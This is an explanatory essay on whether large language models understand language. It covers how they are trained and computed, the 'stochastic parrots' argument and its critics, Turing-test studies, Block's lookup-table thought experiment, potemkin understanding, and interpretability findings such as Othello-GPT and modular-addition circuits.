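# Tests for understanding in language models that look beyond conversation

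## How language models work and what the parrot claim says

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these models understand text. Conversation provides little evidence either way, because a good enough imitation of understanding would produce the same answers. Some researchers therefore look inside the model, at the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, the stored numbers that govern the computation, and the effects of changing either. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported signs of global broadcast, the sharing of one internal representation among many processes. Much of the argument over findings like these involves the phrase "stochastic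 parrot", which four researchers introduced in 2021 for a system that produces language without reference to meaning.

### Predicting the next token

Suppose a language model is given the unfinished sentence "Mia left the ice in the sun, and it". A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. A typical tokeniser would produce ten tokens, nine words and a comma. The model then uses these tokens to compute how likely each token in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. The vocabulary usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. A good model gives "melted" a high probability and "sang" almost none.

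A new model starts with random weights (the stored numbers, also called parameters), so its predictions are useless. Developers then train it on text whose continuation is already known. If the text reads "and it melted", the training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to "melted". The penalty is 1.61 if *p* was 0.2 and 0.22 if *p* was 0.8. The program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, then shifts every weight slightly in that direction. Engineers call this procedure stochastic gradient descent, "stochastic" because each step uses a random batch of text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) listed OpenAI's GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes of training text; later models have trained on far more text. Developers don't write in rules about ice, so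 anything the weights encode about it is there because it lowered the penalty.

To produce text, the software picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Training also involves chance.

A model fresh from this training only continues documents, and may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training it, first on sample dialogues and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, people or other models rate them, and the training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Many recent models also earn reward for mathematics or code that a program can check. In an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender says that chatbots speak our language partly because companies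 hired people to write dialogues. After post-training, the probabilities lean towards the answers that earned reward and no longer estimate how an existing document would continue. "Next-token predictor" therefore describes the output format correctly but leaves out part of the training.

### Inside the network

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. The model first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers; in GPT-3 the list has 12,288 entries. This vector begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-3 has 96 layers. With a rescaling step left out, each of them does this to the vector *x* at a position:

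*x′* = *x* + the outputs of the attention heads

*x″* = *x′* + the output of the MLP block

Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. The vector the model computes at a given layer and position is called an activation, and internal evidence comes mainly from activations.

Attention heads move information between positions. At "it", a head computes a query vector, along with a key and a value for "it" and every earlier token. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and converts them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at "it". If the query at "it" matches the key at "ice", the vector at "it" gains information from "ice". Another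 head might bring in information from "sun". Researchers have to find out by experiment which head does what in a real model.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero or close to it, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. An idealized entry in the longer list might turn positive only when the vector carries information about both ice and heat, and its output would then raise the score of "melted", but real entries rarely have such a clear role. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "it" into one score per vocabulary token, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities.

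By then, the vector at "it" may contain little more than a weighted record of which words tend to appear near "ice" and "sun", or may encode a situation in which a solid thing is lying in the heat and changing. The architecture permits both, and either would put "melted" at the top of the list.

### What the 2021 paper claimed

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell") argued that ever larger models brought environmental harm and financial costs, rested on training data too large for anyone to document, and drew research effort away from other approaches to language. The parrot comparison appears late in the paper, in a passage about how readers interpret text. The four wrote that people communicate by modelling one another's beliefs and intentions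 and cannot help doing the same with any fluent text, so readers find an author behind it even when a machine produced it. They instead described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes several harms that follow directly from this: text that spreads the prejudices of its sources, easily produced propaganda for extremist message boards, and mistranslations that read fluently. It cites a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In each case, synthetic text enters a conversation with nobody accountable for it. The phrase "stochastic parrot" was therefore a warning to people who read and deploy such text, based on a claim about the machine.

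Bender and colleagues had two grounds for that claim. The first was experimental. Researchers had altered tests of language understanding to remove accidental cues, and had shown that models were exploiting those cues. That evidence concerned the generation of BERT, a Google model from 2018, and can't be extended to a later model until someone repeats the work on it. The second ground was theoretical. They argued that languages pair form with meaning but training text contains only form, so a model trained on text has no access to meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated this argument in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable. If the argument holds, it applies to text-only models of any size.

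### The authors' restatements in 2026

Two of the four returned to the phrase in 2026, Mitchell with "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot" and Bender with "Stochastic parrots: frequently unasked questions". Both pieces give reasons not to call AI in general a stochastic parrot. According to Manheim's essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI systems", a wider category. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never named a coherent set of technologies, since people apply it to protein-structure prediction, chess programs and face matching as well as to language models.

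Mitchell, as quoted by Manheim, also said that people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that language models are intelligent, "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". Manheim doubts that the original phrase argued this, and treats naming the error as a goal the authors had in making their argument. The 2021 text supports Mitchell well, since the parrot sentence ends a discussion of why readers see coherence that, according to the authors, nobody put there. But even if fluency is poor evidence of understanding, language models might still understand. To show that they don't, the authors needed their separate argument about form and meaning.

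Bender has kept to that argument. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she says that language models manipulate only form and imitate how people use language in many contexts. She told El Español that readers imagine a mind behind the text, but that in this case there is none. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she answers the retort, tweeted by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that people are parrots too. She says people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases mean something to them and they intend to communicate.

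In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) also object to describing what software does with verbs such as "recognize" and "understand". They repeat a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND assumes what he needs to prove. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he can convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. Sceptics and interpretability researchers could both accept this as a rule of evidence.

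### Three denials under one phrase

Manheim counts at least seven distinct claims that people make under the parrot label, including that models cannot revise their beliefs, that they have no goals, and that they cannot take part in the social practice of giving reasons. He finds three in the 2021 paper: that models lack the right kind of internal process, that training by gradient descent cannot produce understanding, and that language needs social grounding. A coarser division works better for weighing internal evidence. It separates claims about what the model's words are connected to, what the model represents, and how it computes.

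Bender and her co-authors have asserted outright, in 2021 and since, that **a language model's words refer to nothing and express no intention**. When someone at a picnic says "it melted", "it" refers to a particular lump of ice that the speaker has seen, and the speaker wants a listener to know about it. On Bender's account, neither is true when a language model produces the same words. A reader who commented on Manheim's essay thought that reference to the world was the important item missing from his list. Tools that fetch live data may not change this. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, considers a model with access to a train timetable and replies that the state of the train still reaches it as text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) ties intention to responsibility. It argues that software that steers a model's output towards a style or topic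 does not give the model communicative intent, and that one test for such intent is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

**Another part of the parrot claim is that the model has no internal model of what the text describes.** The paper states this in a single clause, which says the text is not grounded in "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind". The paper's reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That supports the claim about intentions and perhaps the claim about readers. It gives much weaker support to the claim about the world, because many sentences about ice might teach a network how ice behaves whether or not anyone was sharing a thought with it. Salvaggio treats the claims about the world and the reader as separate. He can accept that a model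 has a model of "its own" world, made of the ways people write. He finds the denial about readers the hardest to accept, since a whole industry tunes these systems to an imagined reader. He also points out that the clause concerns what the *text* is grounded on. A network might hold an accurate record of the ice that had no effect on its next word, and the paper's sentence would still be true. To refute it, a researcher has to find the record and show that the output depends on it.

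People who later used the parrot claim differ from the paper on whether **the model only recombines stored associations**. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a model as "stitching together" sequences it has observed, which does suggest cutting and pasting. Manheim takes this definition to describe a Markov chain, a table of how often each token follows the ones before it, and he considers that version refuted. A commenter on his essay replied that the paper never equated the two. The text supports the commenter, since it contrasts transformers with older n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous five or fewer, and grants that what BERT and GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure is an interesting question.

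A literal table is impossible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible contexts of ten tokens, the length of the sentence about Mia, and no body of text could fill more than a tiny fraction of the rows. The model has to build its prediction from parts, and the dispute is over how it does this.

The cruder claim, that a model repeats its training data, comes mostly from other people. El País explains the metaphor that way. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, the organisers of a public debate asked whether models understand or are "just mimicking training data". One of the four authors has rejected the idea that models play back text verbatim. In a passage that another commenter quotes under Manheim's essay, she writes that models build statistical representations of language and use them to "parrot smaller spans of text" that make a probable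 continuation.

Evidence from inside a model bears on some of these denials more than others. It bears directly on the denial that a model does more than recombine associations, because that denial is about mechanism. Researchers can trace which heads and MLP blocks raised the score of "melted" and check whether the same components work for sentences unlike any in the training text. They can also test the denial of an internal model, once the parties agree on what would count as one. For example, if part of the vector at "it" encodes that the ice is in the heat, changing that part to encode a freezer should make "melted" less likely. The denial of reference and intention is harder to test with internal evidence. A state that worked as a goal would be relevant to intention, but under the parrot claim, reference and accountability depend on relations between the system and things and people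 outside it, and measurements of activations alone do not show whether those relations exist.

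## Why passing as a conversationalist proves little

Very different processes can produce the same replies in conversation, including processes that nobody would credit with understanding. Talking to a system is still the simplest way to test whether it understands. Anyone can do it without access to the weights, and teachers test their pupils in much the same way.

### Turing's replacement question

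In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a party game. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and he thought it absurd to take them from ordinary usage, because an opinion poll could then settle the matter. In the party game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

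Turing proposed that winning the game was sufficient for thinking. He conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose for that reason, but he saw no need to worry about this if some machine could win. How the machine produces its replies does not affect the result.

### Language models in the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego released the best-known recent results in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version in 2026. They used the three-party format, described in PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, in which a judge chats by text with two hidden partners at once, one a person and one a program. After five minutes the judge decides which is the person. If judges cannot tell the program from a human, they should pick it as the person about half the time.

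| Program | Instructions | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | none | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% |

The persona prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says that with the right prompts the models can show the same tone, directness, humour and fallibility as people. GPT-4.5 passed as human twice as often with this prompt, although its weights stayed the same. Instructions for sounding like a shy young person could hardly have doubled the model's understanding of anything else, so the test must be highly sensitive to conversational style.

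ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, finds keywords in a message and replies with a stock phrase linked to the highest-ranked one. It still fooled nearly a quarter of the judges, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a later test in Finnish with a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers expected Finnish to be harder for a model because training data contain less of it and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT through a web page, for at least three rounds. The researchers had ChatGPT write its own instructions, which were to seem like a credible ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one, use incomplete sentences and sometimes forget details. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were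 too uncertain to count either way. The researchers had declared in advance that they would count a result not significantly different from chance as a pass. This criterion is lenient because a test with only 36 verdicts could easily miss a moderate ability to spot the machine.

The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 rounds they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only 2. In earlier studies where people imitated members of other social groups, language had been the most reliable clue. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a system can convincingly present itself as a member of a particular social world, and that the outcome depends partly on what judges believe machines can do. They also think critics underrate how much competence fluent conversation takes. That is a fair point, but a system could converse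 competently without understanding what the conversation is about. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

### Block's table of replies

Better judges would not solve the problem, according to the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He began by repairing the test. He replaced the judges' verdicts with an assumed definition of a "sensible" reply, and he required a capacity to reply sensibly to anything the other party might type, so that a lucky pass would not count. On the repaired view, intelligence is simply that capacity. Block used "intelligence" for the possession of thought or reason, so his argument also applies to understanding in the sense of having an internal model and using it flexibly. It runs as follows:

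1. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
2. A large team with unlimited time and money could list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine could use this list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on.
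4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour, which makes it intelligent on the repaired view.
5. But all it does is search a list, and it is not intelligent.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. Most of the dispute is about the fifth step, where he writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If the machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and whose brilliant play is therefore no evidence that he can play chess.

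Block's argument doesn't, as it stands, support the similar complaint people make about language models, that any wit in the output belongs to whoever wrote the training text. He says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. He considers it unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. He also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He imagines Martians who publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be quite different from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

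A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this follows from its linguistic behaviour rather than, as Block thought, from its internal processes. If so, the example gives no reason to look inside. But Block stipulated that the machine answers every possible input sensibly, so a critic has to find something in its behaviour that still reveals the lack of intelligence, or show that the stipulation is incoherent.

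### What the size of the table rules out

A more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose a conversation lasts 100 words and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible strings is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the 10⁴⁰⁰ strings are gibberish that the table could leave out, but if only ten words on average made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ strings would remain. For an hour-long test, Block considers 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 turns, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

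He also describes a machine that needs less storage because it keeps a branching tree, with only one reply for each thing the interrogator might type. The number of branches then depends only on the interrogator's words. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 words and has ten options for each, the tree needs 10⁵⁰ branches, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth. GPT-3's 175 billion weights hold about 2.8 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, which is less than one bit for every 10³⁷ branches.

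A full table of replies is as infeasible as a literal table of next-token predictions. A program of feasible size has to reuse the same stored material for many different inputs, which works only if it exploits regularities in those inputs. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of compact internal processing, even before anyone inspects the model's activations.

Block answers that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. He reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed the size objection on him at a conference in 1978 and favoured an amended definition. Under that definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. Block replies that accepting this amendment means conceding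 his point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also finds it ambiguous, because human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by, and a cut-down version of his machine might do that too.

Block's machine shows that sensible conversation does not *logically* guarantee understanding, while the arithmetic shows that no actual chatbot works by looking up whole conversations. But the arithmetic reveals little about which regularities a chatbot uses. ELIZA is compact without looking up whole conversations, and a program might combine millions of shallow regularities, such as that a question beginning with "who" calls for a name. Block suggests a hybrid with a modest number of stored trees and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. He notes that it would only have to converse as well as most people do, and most people in a long test would get bored and misread things.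 A program that encoded the situations under discussion could also be compact, and a five-minute test might not distinguish it from one that relied on shallow tricks.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

A test can also check whether a system applies what it has just explained. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem meant to follow that scheme with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, recognised that the word did not rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues report this example in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and name the pattern after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

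The definition of potemkin understanding starts with *X*, the set of all strings relevant to a concept such as the haiku. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each string it treats as valid and 0 to the others, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad ones, so an examiner can detect the mistake with a few questions. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation would answer correctly throughout. A model has potemkin understanding if its *f* matches *f*\* on every question in a keystone but differs from *f*\* on some other string. So an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if the model's possible misunderstandings are all ones that people could have.

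Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the generation tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 28% of the classification questions. The published classification rate is 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the result of guessing, which gets half of the questions wrong.

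In a further test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged, in a separate query, whether their output was an example. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time overall. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and between 1% and 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises several objections. Students memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues also measured no human baseline, and say only that people who understood the concepts would not make errors like those in their examples. The post's author suspects that the researchers rescaled the figures to inflate them, and halves them all. This goes too far, because the researchers rescaled only the classification column in that table,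 and the 40% rates are plain error rates. The author still accepts that the results are some evidence of poor generalisation, and guesses that people would do better.

Another problem is that the definition is so strict. A single wrong answer in *X* makes *f* differ from *f*\*, so a poet who once miscounts syllables would not fully understand the haiku. An error rate of 40% is too high to be explained by occasional slips, but without a human baseline nobody knows how much of it reflects misunderstanding and how much reflects the difficulty of the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter test that also required correct classifications before they credited a model with the concept, but performance on further questions improved only modestly.

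The study gives good reason not to treat a model's correct definition of a concept as proof that it can use the concept, at least for models of that generation. It gives less support to the paper's claim of "deeper internal incoherence in concept representations", because the researchers examined no activations. They found the failures by testing more of the models' behaviour, which someone who distrusts internal evidence could take as an argument for longer and better exams.

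### Proofs, programs and other behaviour

Some behaviour can be judged without relying on anyone's impression of the system. Code can be run against tests, and a proof can be checked for validity however mechanical its style. Such checks also reward ability that a Turing test may penalise. Turing himself remarked that a person pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine pretending to be a person has to hide its speed and accuracy, and the Finnish instructions told ChatGPT to avoid understanding things "too quickly and perfectly".

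New problems make the most useful tests, since a model cannot have memorised their solutions. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers set new problems every year. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while former medallists graded OpenAI's at the company's request. Models have since attempted research mathematics, where proofs are harder to verify. Few people may be competent to check a long argument, and fluent prose can hide a gap in a proof. A formal proof that a program can check avoids this problem, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem.

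Such results most strongly challenge the view that a model only recombines stored associations. A correct solution to a new problem refutes the crude version of this view, that models repeat their training data. It doesn't refute a subtler version, because the model might have combined familiar proof techniques in a new order. But mathematicians do that too, so anyone defending the subtler version would have to explain what else human mathematics involves.

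*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that imitates the steps people take in thinking through a problem is reasoning, because the process can yield new information, unlike a parrot's imitation of speech. This is persuasive for tasks that consist only of carrying out steps. For example, someone who correctly copies the procedure for long division has divided. But the paper does not extend the argument to every mental ability. It accepts that good performance on tasks about other people's beliefs is not enough to establish a theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others.

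The claim that language models have no internal model is also somewhat harder to defend, because a solver has to keep track of the objects in a problem and the constraints on them. However, reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and they may do some of the tracking in that text rather than in their activations. Success does not show how much of the tracking happens in each.

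Success in mathematics is weak evidence against the claim that a language model's words lack reference and intention. A proof-checking program accepts or rejects a proof by its form alone, so a system with access only to form should do best in formal mathematics. Bender and her co-authors could accept every verified proof and still hold that the model's words about Mia's ice refer to nothing.

### The case for judging by behaviour alone

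Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for understanding behind behaviour. Gilbert Ryle, whom Block quotes, held that when we call a performance intelligent we are asking about "capacities, skills, habits", not hidden causes. Dennett's version of this view relies on the *intentional stance*, in which we predict a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. A player can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and knows the rules, then working out what it ought to do. In practice, nobody could make the same prediction by following every transistor. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and inspecting its insides would reveal no further fact about whether it does.

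Everyday practice supports this view. People decide that a colleague understands a contract without examining her brain, and a strange brain scan would not convince them that she had never understood the contracts she had drafted. Turing similarly called it a polite convention to assume that everyone thinks. It would be arbitrary to hold machines to a stricter standard. Interpreting internal evidence also seems to depend on behaviour. Researchers can say that an activation pattern stands for heat only because it appears when the input concerns heat, and because changing it alters the model's later output about heat.

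Even on this view, a five-minute conversation proves little, because the dispositions that matter cover everything a system would do in any circumstances, and a chat samples very few of them. The Potemkin results illustrate how badly a small sample can mislead when the system is not a person. Dennett also accepted a restriction on method in response to Block's machine, so what happens inside a system matters somewhat on his view.

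Someone who identifies understanding with dispositions therefore still has a practical reason to examine the mechanism. Suppose two models both complete the sentence about Mia's ice with "melted", one because "ice" and "sun" occur together and the other because it encodes the temperature around the ice. They would probably give different answers if Mia left the ice in the sun at an Antarctic station at minus forty degrees. An examiner who thought to ask about that case could find the difference, but a researcher who had found the mechanism could predict it without having thought of the case.

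## What could count as understanding, and the argument from internal evidence

A researcher who searches a model's activations for understanding has to know what would count as understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, 2022) reports a 2022 survey of natural-language-processing researchers on whether some model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed that one could and 49% disagreed. The question did not specify which sense, so two people could agree about everything language models do and still answer it differently.

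*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer give no definition of their own, and proposes one based on a system's answers and explanations. That definition is behavioural, so people who accept it need internal evidence only as a shortcut. Four other accounts matter more here. They define understanding, respectively, as having an internal model of something and using it flexibly, grasping the principle that unifies many cases, being connected to what one's words refer to, and grasping a meaning consciously.

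### Understanding and knowledge

Someone who hears from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why the tides rise and fall. According to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, whose example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), she would keep asking questions until she saw how the cause produces the effect. Many philosophers think understanding involves an ability as well as knowledge. A mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others.

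Other philosophers doubt that this ability distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge needs abilities too, since a driver knows that the light is red only if he would have noticed had it been green. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that understanding is a kind of knowledge. This dispute matters little for testing a language model. A model can pick up the sentence "the moon's gravity causes the tides" from thousands of web pages, so repeating it is weak evidence of understanding on either view. A better test is to ask the model what would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away.

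This literature is mostly about understanding how things work, whereas the parrot claim is about understanding language. Mitchell and Krakauer connect the two by arguing that people who understand a sentence have the concepts it describes. They take these concepts to be mental models of things, situations and causes.

### An internal model and its flexible use

Stephen Grimm compares what people grasp when they understand something to a map of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which. Someone who has grasped the map can change one value and work out what happens to the rest. For Mia's ice, the variables might include the air temperature, the sunshine and the state of the ice. Setting the temperature to minus forty keeps the ice solid, and a person can use the same map to work out whether there will be a puddle.

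*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as seeing connections and sorts the evidence from inside models into three tiers. The two lower tiers are relevant here. In the paper's terms, a model has *conceptual understanding* of something if it has a single internal representation, called a feature, for the many ways texts describe that thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

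*State-of-the-world understanding* links features into facts and sometimes updates them. The test case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players flip each other's discs, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. Li compares the model to a crow that listens to games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like the current board. They rearrange some seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

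Li and colleagues did much the same to the model. They worked out from its activations which squares were black, white or empty, then changed the activations so that they represented a black disc as white. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Beckmann and Queloz accept this as understanding of a changing state of affairs, but warn that a board has only 64 squares and the world is far less orderly. Another team found that the model seemed to rely less on its record of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

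Othello-GPT is a better example of an internal model than of flexible use, because it uses its representation of the board only to find legal moves. Anthropic reports wider use in its 2026 work on Claude, where the model used one representation of France to recall the country's capital, currency and continent.

### Grasping a unifying principle

Ptolemy's system of epicycles predicted where the planets would appear, but only Newton explained their motion with a single law of gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer use this history to describe human understanding as a progression towards compressed, causal models. A system could therefore have a working internal model and still lack the principle that explains why the model works.

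The highest tier in Beckmann and Queloz's scheme is *principled understanding*, and their main example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap round after 112, as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 (126 − 113). At first, the network memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

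Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it did this. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles of *a* and *b* with the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. It scores every candidate answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

for five values of *k*. For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, the bracket equals 113, a whole number of turns, so every cosine equals 1. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is hardly worse. Larger values of *k* separate neighbouring answers more sharply, and the correct answer is the only one with a perfect score at every *k*.

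This is good evidence that the network computes sums by a general procedure instead of looking them up. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, including unifying many facts and generalising to new ones. But a pocket calculator also adds by a compact general procedure, and few people think it understands arithmetic. A defender could reply that the network discovered its procedure while engineers built the calculator's, but then the evidence for understanding would come partly from the network's history, not only from its present workings. Requiring flexible use as well would exclude the calculator, and probably this network too.

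Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles that a model learns in training from those it works out when it meets a new kind of problem. They thought models were weak at working out new principles because models had scored poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with unstated rules. That evidence is out of date, since by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version. But the newer scores measure only behaviour, so they don't show how the model finds the rules.

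### Connection to what words refer to

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the demand for reference with the word "tickle", which people connect to a sensation but a language model can connect only to other words. The example combines two demands, because a model that has never felt a tickle lacks the experience and may also lack a link between the word and the thing. A person born without a sense of touch would also lack the experience but could presumably still talk about tickles.

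Othello-GPT is a cleaner test case than the crow in Li's story. The crow overhears a real game, so its seeds plausibly stand for the discs on a particular board. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on random, computer-generated sequences of moves from games that were never played on a physical board. This version tracks positions, so it has an internal model, but someone who thinks understanding requires contact with real things could deny that it understands anything about Othello discs.

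The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a fuel gauge to distinguish what a driver forms a belief about, the fuel, from the instrument that represents it. Suppose a mechanic disconnects the gauge while the needle is at half, and the tank happens to be half full. The dial looks the same as before, so inspecting it alone would not reveal that it no longer measures anything. Internal evidence about language models faces the same difficulty, because on this account two models could have identical activations but differ in whether their words refer to anything.

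### Consciously grasping a meaning

People often feel that they suddenly see what a sentence or a proof means. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground when they don't. Linda Zagzebski argues, more plausibly, that understanding is transparent to the person who has it. Someone might know the sex of a chick without being able to say how they know, but it would be odd to say that someone understood the American Civil War and could explain nothing about it. Grimm denies that understanding is always transparent.

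A surgeon in dreamless sleep still understands anatomy, so understanding cannot require being conscious of anatomy at that moment. Someone who ties understanding to consciousness could reply that the sleeping surgeon understands because she would grasp anatomy consciously if she woke up. It then matters what kind of consciousness the account requires.

The usual distinction, between *phenomenal consciousness* and *access consciousness*, comes from Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block says he can only point to it with synonyms and examples such as tasting or being in pain. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block does not make speech a requirement, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can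 have access-conscious states.

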